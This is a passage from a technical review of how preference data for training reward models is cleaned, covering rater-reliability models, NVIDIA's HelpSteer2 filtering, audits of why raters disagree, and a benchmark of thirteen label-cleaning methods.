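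Some of the flagged labels look like mistakes. In one UltraFeedback example, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. The preferred response gave the right number, then continued with many unrelated questions and answers, some of them wrong. The rejected response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO's confidence in the preference label was 3.7%.

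Cao and colleagues also checked RE-PO's reliability estimates against known values. They added different amounts of noise to copies of a dataset and treated GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimates closely followed the actual rates of agreement with GPT-4o. This shows that the method can measure agreement with a reference, which is useful when the reference is right.

### Signed trust

Another way to describe a rater is to multiply the gap in scores by a trust value that can be negative:

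chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−trust × (score of X − score of Y)))

A trust of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 gives a coin flip, and −1 reverses the scale. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used such values to rank a fixed list of items. Because trust can go below zero, the developer doesn't have to search through every possible combination of honest and adversarial raters. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the same formula by expectation-maximization.

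Crowd-BT and signed trust make different predictions for easy pairs. If the scale gives the better response a 99% chance of winning, a Crowd-BT rater with a reliability of 0.7 picks it only 70% of the time, because errors in that model are as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones. Under signed trust, a rater with a trust of 0.35 picks it 83% of the time. Signed trust therefore suits raters who struggle with close calls, while Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes choose without looking at the responses.

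*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) extends signed trust to reward models with a method called TriTrust. A neural network scores each item from its content, so raters can affect one another's estimates even if no two of them judge the same pair. That suits preference data with one label per pair, though the proof that the data determine the trust values requires some overlap. Doubling all the scores and halving all the trust values would leave every prediction unchanged, so TriTrust sets the largest absolute trust value to 1. It further reduces the influence of low-trust raters through a separate weight on their labels.

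The researchers tested TriTrust on four simulated control tasks with simulated raters. Three of the tasks had four raters, each with their own pairs. Three raters followed the true reward, and the fourth either opposed it or chose at random. The researchers compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, which treats all raters alike, and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to limit the damage from individual wrong labels.

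| Task, with one opposing rater | TriTrust | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep-Into (robot arm) | About 85% success | RIME about half that; PEBBLE and MCP near zero |
| Door-Open (robot arm) | High success | PEBBLE fell sharply |
| Cheetah-Run (running robot) | Score of about 800 | At most 570 |

With a random rater in place of the opposing one, the gaps were smaller. The fourth task, Walker-Walk, had five raters and varied their types and the number of labels. With two reliable raters and three random ones, the walking robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random rater with an opposing rater raised the score to 533, because reversed labels, unlike random ones, still contain information. By 3,000 comparisons the advantage had mostly disappeared.

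### What the models learn about raters A, B and C

The table gives the values that best fit the example raters, assuming that the scale gives the favoured response an 80% chance in every pair and that A has full trust.

| Rater | Picks the favoured response | Crowd-BT or RE-PO reliability | Signed trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows the scale | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| B, flips a coin | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
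| C, all pairs contested | 20% | 0 | −1 |
| C, 30% of pairs contested | 62% | 0.7 | 0.35 |

When every pair is contested, the model trains on the opposite of everything C says. This goes further than deleting C's labels, because it turns them into extra evidence for the view that C rejects.

When 30% of pairs are contested, C loses influence on all pairs, including the 70% where C judges as A does. In RE-PO, a label from C that agrees with the scale has a pull of 0.10, half that of the same label from A. A label from C that disagrees with the scale has a pull of 0.17, compared with 0.80 from A. Suppose a fifth of the raters are like C and the rest are like A. Ordinary training gives a fitted preference of 68% on contested pairs, and deleting C's group raises it to 80%. Weighting by reliability, with 0.7 for C's group and 1 for the rest, gives 77%, which is three-quarters of the increase from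 deletion.

If 70% of pairs are contested, C's trust falls to −0.35. The model then reverses even the labels on which C and the majority agree. If C correctly rejected a response because it contained a false date, training would treat that label as weak evidence in favor of the response.

Trust also drops for people who share the majority's views but hold them mildly. A rater who picks the favoured response 60% of the time on every pair has a trust of 0.29, lower than C's 0.35. This could shift the values the data represent, much as removing inconsistent raters did in the harmfulness ratings Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

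Small samples make individual estimates unreliable. With 20 labels per rater, about the average in the reading study, the standard error of C's trust is about 0.33, so C's trust of 0.35 is hard to distinguish from B's trust of 0. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 70 labels.

When a dataset has several labels per pair, reliability estimates can also make a contested pair look more settled. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates raters' reliabilities and then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Its measure of agreement runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. A 3-to-2 vote scores 0.03 if all five raters are equally reliable, but 0.13 if the three in the majority have a reliability of 0.8 and the two dissenters 0.5. The method limits this effect by keeping every pair's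 weight at or above half the maximum.

### Why "reliable" means "with the majority"

Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value in a fitted signed-trust model leaves each product of trust and score gap unchanged, so the reversed model predicts every label equally well. In one version A is reliable and C is adversarial, and in the other their roles are swapped. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, with each reliability q becoming 1 − q, and more labels of the same kind can't resolve it in either model.

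Developers resolve it by how they start the fit. Chen and colleagues suggest giving every rater a reliability of 1, on the assumption that most raters are good. The first set of scores then follows the majority, and later steps reward raters who agree with it. Their simulation, with 100 items and 100 raters, shows what happens when that assumption fails. The table gives the share of item pairs in the right order:

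| Average reliability | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, all raters start at 1 | Crowd-BT, start from five gold pairs per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

In the last row, Crowd-BT produced nearly the right ranking, but in reverse order. Asking each rater five questions with known answers was enough to correct the order.

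Hosseini and colleagues found a similarly sharp boundary when they tested all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and opposing raters in a group of ten. When reliable raters outnumbered opposing ones, TriTrust learned the correct orientation about 99% of the time. With equal numbers it did little better than chance, and with more opposing raters it learned the reversed reward. In a smaller test with one reliable rater and three opposing ones, it failed in all 200 runs. The outcome also depended on the starting scores. TriTrust begins with all scores equal, so the first update follows the larger group. When the researchers began with large random scores instead, three reliable raters and one opposing rater led to the correct orientation only 36% of the time.

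The scale follows the largest group of raters who consistently agree with each other, so the "reliable majority" can be a minority of the pool. Raters who answer at random have little effect on the scale's direction. In a pool of ten, two raters who agree could outweigh one who opposes them, even if the other seven flip coins.

On factual questions, a few gold pairs can show whether that group is right. Jin and colleagues tested their method by asking 199 online workers which of two countries had more people. They chose this over ranking movies because population has an agreed answer, while movie rankings depend on taste. On questions of taste or value, an answer key only records the preferences of whoever wrote it. If most raters come from one country and disagree with raters from another about what counts as rude, the second group will receive low or negative trust scores. If the developer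 had recruited mostly from the second country, the first group would have received those scores instead.

### Deliberate mislabeling and opposed values

Reversing a rater's labels is easiest to defend when the rater mislabels on purpose, or has misread the instructions and picks the worse response each time. Once reversed, these labels may be as informative as rater A's. Dropping them wastes information, and keeping them unchanged damages the scores. Such a rater would pass the self-consistency checks.

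But the model can't distinguish this person from someone with opposed values. A saboteur who reverses the scale picks the favoured response 20% of the time on every pair, and so does C when all pairs are contested. Both have the same probability of producing any given set of labels, so no method that uses only those labels can separate them. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that inverting a dissenting source is appropriate only when raters share a common objective, and that it could otherwise override valid minority views.

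Strongly negative trust across a broad mix of prompts is better evidence of sabotage or a misunderstanding than of a minority view, because few people have values opposed to the majority's on everything. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics will probably still prefer readable text to gibberish and a true date to a false one.

A developer can use factual questions to test whether a rater with negative trust is reversing answers. Out of eight questions, a careful rater who gets each one right 95% of the time will usually get seven or eight right, while someone who reverses every answer will usually get none. It would be reasonable to flip the rater's labels only if the rater fails the test, and otherwise to treat the negative trust as a disagreement to look into.

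The test doesn't catch a saboteur who reverses only one subject and answers everything else honestly. If that subject makes up 30% of the pairs, the saboteur has a trust of 0.35 and a good score on the factual questions, like C. Telling the two apart takes information from outside the labels, such as an interview or signs that several accounts belong to the same person.

TriTrust's tests show how a single trust value hides which labels a rater reverses. A simulated rater who reversed a random quarter of the labels ended with mildly positive trust, and one who reversed half ended near zero. Both lost influence, although a rater who reverses labels at random needs different treatment from one who reverses them on a single subject.

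### Reliability that varies by topic

The obvious next step is to estimate each rater's reliability separately for each subject. Hosseini and colleagues leave this to future work, but they describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that learns how a rater's expertise changes with the situation. Such a model could give a doctor's judgments more weight on medical prompts without also giving them more weight on poetry.

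Separate trust values for each subject only partly help C. They restore full trust on the 70% of pairs where C agrees with the majority, so C's labels there count as much as A's. On the contested subject, C's signed trust falls from 0.35 to −1, so the model reverses C's dissenting labels, which the single value had only discounted. Czempin and colleagues don't allow negative values, so in their model C's trust on that subject would be zero, which effectively deletes C's labels there. Separate values also need more data, since 200 labels spread over ten subjects leave only 20 for each.

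Shejole and colleagues describe a different approach called BARP, which leaves trust alone and adds a personal adjustment for certain groups of items:

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap in scores + rater's adjustment)))

The adjustment applies only when one of the two items belongs to the group. Suppose the contested pairs all compare a blunt response with a polite one, and the majority prefers the polite one by a gap of 1.39. An adjustment of −2.77 changes the gap to −1.39, which matches C's choices exactly. The model can then account for those choices without discounting C's other labels or reversing the contested ones.

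BARP treats the adjustment as a bias to remove, so the shared scores still follow the majority if A's adjustment is zero. The developer could instead make the adjustments average zero across the pool. With a fifth of raters like C, the shared gap would then be 0.83, which gives the polite response a 70% chance instead of 80%. Both versions fit the labels equally well, so the developer has to decide whether the shared scores should represent the majority or everyone. Either way, the adjustments record who disagreed and about what. A model that estimates reliability separately within groups of like-minded raters could also record this.

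## The HelpSteer2 dataset and its discarded annotations

Reliability models reduce a dissenting rater's influence during training. NVIDIA instead removed much of the disagreement from HelpSteer2, a 2024 preference dataset, before training. Other researchers have since used HelpSteer2 to test automatic cleaning methods, and one group recovered its individual ratings to study why raters disagreed.

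### Keeping the three closest ratings

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 raters in the United States score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it, and the researchers kept only the scores from the three raters who agreed most. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that five raters scored about a fifth of them.

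The researchers then dropped any prompt for which the three remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points on either response. This removed about 10% of the data. They chose the limit as a compromise because raters can differ through personal preference as well as misunderstanding. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

Scale AI, which supplied the raters, ran its own checks and removed the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The two companies excluded about half of the annotations. Keeping three raters and dropping the widest disagreements would remove only about a fifth, so Scale AI's checks probably account for most of the rest. Those checks could remove every label from a rater like C, who dissents only on contested pairs.

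The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters on the same response / average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the checks and the choice of three raters, then to 0.791 after the researchers dropped the widest disagreements. Clearer instructions may explain part of the first rise, since NVIDIA and Scale AI also settled how the guidelines applied to unusual cases.

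Keeping only the ratings closest to each other raises kappa even if the raters judge no better. Suppose five raters give a response 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The average squared difference between two of them is 6.6. Keeping 4, 4 and 3 cuts it to 0.67. In the extreme case, five raters answer a two-way question by flipping coins. At least three of them must give the same answer, so keeping the three that agree most always leaves a unanimous set, and kappa is 1.

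### How much of a minority view survives

If 20% of people hold a view on a two-way question, they supply the three kept answers only when at least three of the five raters hold it:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

The result is the same if the developer calls the last two raters only when the first three disagree, because three matching answers are already a majority of five. The table compares this rule with simpler ones:

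| People who hold the view | Items it wins with one rater | With a majority of three | With the closest three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

A reward model trained on the kept answers would learn a preference of 94% instead of 80%, and the gap in scores would double from 1.39 to 2.79. If a fifth of raters are like C and the rest are like A, who follows the shared scale, the favoured response gets 68% of individual labels on contested pairs. After the filter, it wins 81% of those items, close to the 80% it would get if C's group were deleted.

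Dropping an entire divided item removes both sides' labels. The reward model then learns less about that subject, but the filter does not make the majority's view appear unanimous.

### The same filter in later datasets

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released direct comparisons of the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response was much better) to 3 (the second was much better). They could not choose 0, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers again kept the three closest answers and dropped tasks on which these differed by more than 2 points. For example, if four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest answers would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the researchers would drop the task.

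The two steps raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. The researchers concluded that removing outlying annotations effectively improves agreement, which is true by construction. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to 0, which raised kappa to 0.878.

These rules remove from the training data all visible disagreement about which response is better. Raters who prefer opposite responses can be within 2 points of each other only if they answer −1 and 1. Three answers that mix −1 and 1 average −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair is removed. On every remaining pair, all the kept raters prefer the same response. A task with answers of 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2 also stays in the data, but only the three 2s are kept, so it looks unanimous.

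Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the filter to a larger collection that covers science, programming and 13 natural languages besides English. The finished dataset has 40,476 samples and a kappa of 0.890. The researchers say that a wide spread among the closest three answers suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important, but the filter treats both cases alike.

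*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* audits how often a held-out rater in this dataset agreed with the others on which response was better. The rate was 100% for medium or strong preferences, though the paper cautions that this does not imply universal agreement. The filter probably produced that figure. If two kept raters favour a response, at least one of them by 2 points or more, any third rating within the filter's limit must favour it too.

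### Whether filtering improved the reward models

RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. NVIDIA's model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The same base model scored 79.1% when trained on Open Assistant, 73.9% on HH-RLHF and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. A larger NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0%, the highest on the leaderboard in June 2024.

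Those comparisons can't isolate the filter, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters. The closest test came with HelpSteer2-Preference, when Wang and colleagues retrained their reward model on less heavily filtered versions of the data:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
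| Divided tasks restored | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| Divided tasks and all annotations restored | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

The researchers take this as support for smaller, cleaner datasets. But keeping only the three closest annotations, which shifts influence from the minority to the majority, accounts for only 0.4 points of the gain. In another run, removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench also changed the score by 0.4 points. Dropping tasks that divided annotators added one point without favouring either side. A developer could drop those tasks and use every annotation on the rest, apparently with little loss in score.

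RewardBench also counts one response in each pair as correct. A reward model that ignored every minority taste could get a perfect score, so its scores don't measure how the filter affected people who disagreed. The same problem affects HelpSteer3-Preference, whose reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the previous best.

### Why the raters disagreed

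Xu and colleagues note that the first release of HelpSteer2 contained only average scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose team included three of HelpSteer2's creators, obtained the individual annotations for *Diverging Preferences*, including those on tasks that NVIDIA had dropped. They also obtained the individual annotations for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary online workers.

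Zhang and colleagues called a pair divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each preference from the difference between a rater's two helpfulness scores. They found that 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs were divided. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

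These percentages depend partly on the number of raters. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will disagree 48% of the time and four will disagree 59% of the time. The datasets also asked different questions, so the higher figure for MultiPref doesn't show that its raters had more varied tastes.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

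| Cause of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 22% | 20% |
| Verbosity | 44% | 38% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% | 14% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 0% | 16% |
| What the AI is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 4% | 5% |
| Two different refusals | 0% | 20% |
| Errors in a response | 24% | 14% |

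The coders agreed moderately well. Kappa, which counted them as agreeing only when they chose exactly the same set of causes, was 0.58 for HelpSteer2 and 0.59 for MultiPref. A measure that gave partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.62 and 0.68, respectively. The samples were small, and even with 100 pairs, a share of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater error. This is plausible, but their coding can't establish it. The last category covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or considered minor, but no category covers inattentive raters. The coders also inferred the causes from the responses, and two responses almost always differ in length or format. If a careless rater picked one at random, a coder could easily attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

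A modest amount of carelessness could create many such disagreements. Suppose all careful raters would agree on a pair, but 10% of labels are coin flips. At least one of four raters will then dissent 19% of the time. Coding a sample of pairs on which raters agreed would help test whether verbosity explains the disagreements. If the responses in those pairs differed in verbosity just as often, it would be a poor explanation.

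### Tastes and values

Few of the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 should be called values. Wanting a shorter answer or fewer bullet points is usually a matter of taste, and people who read an ambiguous prompt differently may have the same values. The clearest candidates for differences in values are disagreements about safety and refusals. In HelpSteer2, only 4% of divided pairs, or about 1% of all pairs, involved a choice between complying and refusing. In MultiPref, safety and the two kinds of refusal dispute together affected between 20% and 41% of divided pairs, depending on how much they overlapped.

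Much of the difference comes from the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection designed to test harmlessness, while NVIDIA told its raters to flag unsafe content and excluded it. NVIDIA's raters also all lived in the United States. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how often people disagree over values when prompts cover contested subjects.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such subjects in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. Twenty participants judged responses to 107 prompts drawn from local online discussions. Each prompt had three responses and was assigned to three participants. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. One example is whether Malaysia's independence dates from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

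The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show coherent local or practical grounds for accepting responses that a single-winner rule would discard.

Tastes still matter for screening. A rater who consistently prefers brief answers is doing the job properly, and dropping that rater's labels makes the reward model less representative. But users can correct for this by asking a chatbot for a shorter answer, while they can't as easily undo the reward model's effect on which requests the chatbot refuses.

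### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn which pairs divide people. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B, using either the majority's choice or every rater's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average helpfulness gap of 1.57 points on pairs with high agreement and 1.22 on divided pairs. On pairs with strong preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34.

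Some gap is reasonable, because most raters can still prefer one response in a divided pair. But the model rewarded responses that pleased one side of a dispute nearly as much as responses that everyone preferred. Those rewards would do little to train a language model to produce responses acceptable to both sides.

The researchers then trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of opinions on each response. One version uses every rater's label to predict an average score and a variance. It treats a score difference of less than 0.5 between two responses as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If half the raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the model can fit this with equal averages and a large variance. A standard model can only set the scores equal, as it would for a tie. Another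 version predicts how many raters will give a response each of the five helpfulness scores.

They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
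| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| All five scores | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. Training an ordinary model on all the labels did not help, so keeping dissenting labels is not enough if the model cannot represent disagreement. Still, an AUROC of 0.648 means the model ranks the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time. A developer could use it to choose which pairs need more raters, but it is too inaccurate for choosing which labels to delete.

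A predicted variance can be hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that ordinary pairwise choices can't determine it, since they reveal gaps in scores only relative to the noise. They add two labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal-curve values for the chances of exceeding the two thresholds, then:

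standard deviation = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

For example, if a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, then z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0, and both the average and the standard deviation are 1. Fang and colleagues report that their method outperformed others on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. However, their threshold labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the variance may partly reflect how those systems score responses rather than differences between people.

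*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a set of reward models instead. If 80% of people prefer one response in a pair, about 80% of the models should score it higher. This preserves the split on each pair, but without rater identities, the individual models may not match any real group of people.

None of these methods separates sincere disagreement from carelessness, because random answers also widen the apparent range of opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest first checking whether raters are consistent, then treating disagreement as genuine on items that pass and counting unreliable answers as a separate source of uncertainty. They warn that excluding inconsistent raters may discard valid information, and suggest giving them less weight instead.

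The AI judges usually used to test cleaned datasets can also favour one side when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs that divided raters, about as often as on pairs with high agreement (73.1%). When raters disagreed over whether to comply or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A filter that removed raters who favour refusals could therefore raise a model's win rate without removing any mistakes.

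### What developers disclosed

Developers vary in how much they reveal about their raters. OpenAI described its hiring tests for InstructGPT in 2022, whereas Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave little more than the size of its training data, according to Wang and colleagues. NVIDIA published its full guidelines for HelpSteer2 but not the raters' pay, because Scale AI considered it commercially sensitive.

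The 2025 paper on HelpSteer3-Preference describes its raters in unusual detail. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming tasks, and a company called Translated supplied those for other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, programming raters needed work experience, and no rater was allowed to use a language model to help them decide.

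Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's raters gave strong preferences more often than Translated's, and suggested that the companies may train raters differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fully fits the data, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, who mostly gave mild preferences, and the programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones but drew strong preferences.

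*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's report on its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a filter based on responses instead of raters. Trained raters picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on those features. This would also remove many disputes about verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in the audit, without penalizing raters for taking the less popular side.

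*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, reports how many judgments its checks removed and that 821 judgments from 87 participants remained. Its instructions asked for overall preferences and did not present personalized answers as better, so readers can tell that the researchers did not screen people for disagreeing with a preferred answer. The recovered HelpSteer2 annotations allow a similar check on NVIDIA's own filter, but not on Scale AI's decisions about whom to trust.

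## A benchmark of thirteen cleaning methods

NVIDIA could clean HelpSteer2 by comparing several people's ratings of the same response. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so developers often use another AI model to find labels that look wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, ran the broadest test of whether such cleaning helps. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, then compares language models trained on the cleaned data with those trained on the original data.

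The datasets are HH-RLHF (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), HelpSteer2 (8,677) and PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996). NVIDIA had already filtered HelpSteer2. PKU-SafeRLHF contains responses to harmful prompts, and people and AI models labeled those responses together.

### Reward gaps, votes and AI judges

Yeh and Li train eight models on the dataset they want to clean, changing only the random seed. They average the eight margins (also called reward gaps) for each label and flag the labels with the lowest averages. They try flagging 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data.

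Averaging evens out chance differences between training runs, but all eight models are trained on the same labels. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, points out that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority group's preferences. A low reward gap may therefore mean only that the rater disagreed with the majority.

The effect on a minority depends heavily on the share of labels flagged. Suppose a fifth of raters are like C, the dissenter on contested pairs, the rest are like A, and 30% of pairs are contested. If the models learn the exact percentages, an unpopular choice has a margin of −1.39 on uncontested pairs and −0.75 on contested ones. Flagging 10% of labels affects only uncontested pairs. Dropping 20% also removes most of the dissent on contested pairs, raising the favoured response's share there from 68% to 85%. Dropping 30% removes every dissenting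 label in the dataset.

The voting rule instead uses six public reward models, chosen for their high scores on RewardBench. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. One version flags a label when at least four of the six vote against it, and a stricter version requires all six. Because these models were trained on other data, the rule can remove labels that most of a dataset's own raters agree on. For example, if 80% of raters in some country prefer a response that the public models score lower, the rule removes their labels and keeps those of the other 20%.

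For the AI judge, Yeh and Li ask GPT-4o to score both responses from 1 to 10, considering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. They flag the label if the rejected response scores higher. Cleaning HH-RLHF this way costs about $350.

Eight of the thirteen methods come from the reward gap, the two votes and the AI judge, each of which has one version that drops flagged labels and another that flips them. The other five use rules of thumb. Two of these keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety, and ignore which response the rater preferred. The other three measure how much a prompt helps a language model predict the response.

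### Dropping and flipping

Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs. Flipping a label therefore also changes which response the model learns to imitate. A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses, with these averages:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
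| Reward gap, drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| AI judge, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
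| Varied prompts only | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Dropping pairs by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods to raise the average on all four datasets. Flipping labels by the same vote halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. The four flipping methods in the table lowered the score in 13 of 16 cases.

Flipping corrects wrong labels but also makes correct ones wrong, so it adds useful information only if more than half of the flagged labels were wrong. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so neither ranking of them was worth learning. Some of the flagged labels were also correct.

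A better filter can make flipping labels much safer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, people agreed with 57% of the flips made by a filter based on one older reward model and 92% of those made by a filter that combined two reward models. But agreement doesn't prove that the original label was a mistake. If 80% of people prefer one response, a randomly chosen checker will approve of flipping a sincere dissenting label 80% of the time.

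On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule, which drops only the labels that all six models reject, cut the score to 3.27, while the majority rule raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain, because the majority rule drops all of those labels and more. Training may be unstable on this dataset, in which case the gain to 8.48 also deserves some caution.

The reward gap performed worse than its row in the table suggests, because Yeh and Li chose which percentage to report after seeing the results. Across the four percentages and four datasets, dropping pairs by reward gap beat the original data in only six of 16 cases, and never on UltraFeedback.

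### Other training methods and models

Yeh and Li also tested the majority vote with seven training methods besides DPO. Dropping the labels it flagged raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases. The largest drop was with CPO on HelpSteer2, from 6.92 to 4.31. When they used DPO to train four other base models, the average reward rose in 11 of 16 cases.

Six of the seven failures were on HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. NVIDIA had already removed much of the disagreement from HelpSteer2, so there was probably less to gain from further cleaning. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which may make fewer careless choices than crowdworkers. This kind of cleaning is likely to help less on data that someone has already cleaned.

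### Whether the scores measure better data

The voters and the scorer are all reward models, so they may share preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions on survey questions with those of different social groups. The models tended to favour the same groups, and their rankings of the groups had an average rank correlation of 0.67. If the six voters remove labels that express an unpopular preference, a scorer that shares the voters' preferences will favour the model trained on the remaining labels.

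Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models. Across all three scorers, dropping pairs by majority vote raised 11 of 12 averages. The gains are therefore not a quirk of one scorer, but they could still reflect a bias that all three share. One of the two added scorers also comes from the same series as one of the voting models.

GPT-4o also compared responses from the cleaned and original models on 200 prompts per dataset. The majority-vote models had win-tie rates between 65% and 77%. These figures are inflated because ties count in the cleaned model's favour. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 65%. The win-tie rate was still 70.5% on HelpSteer2 with CPO, where the average reward fell by more than a third.

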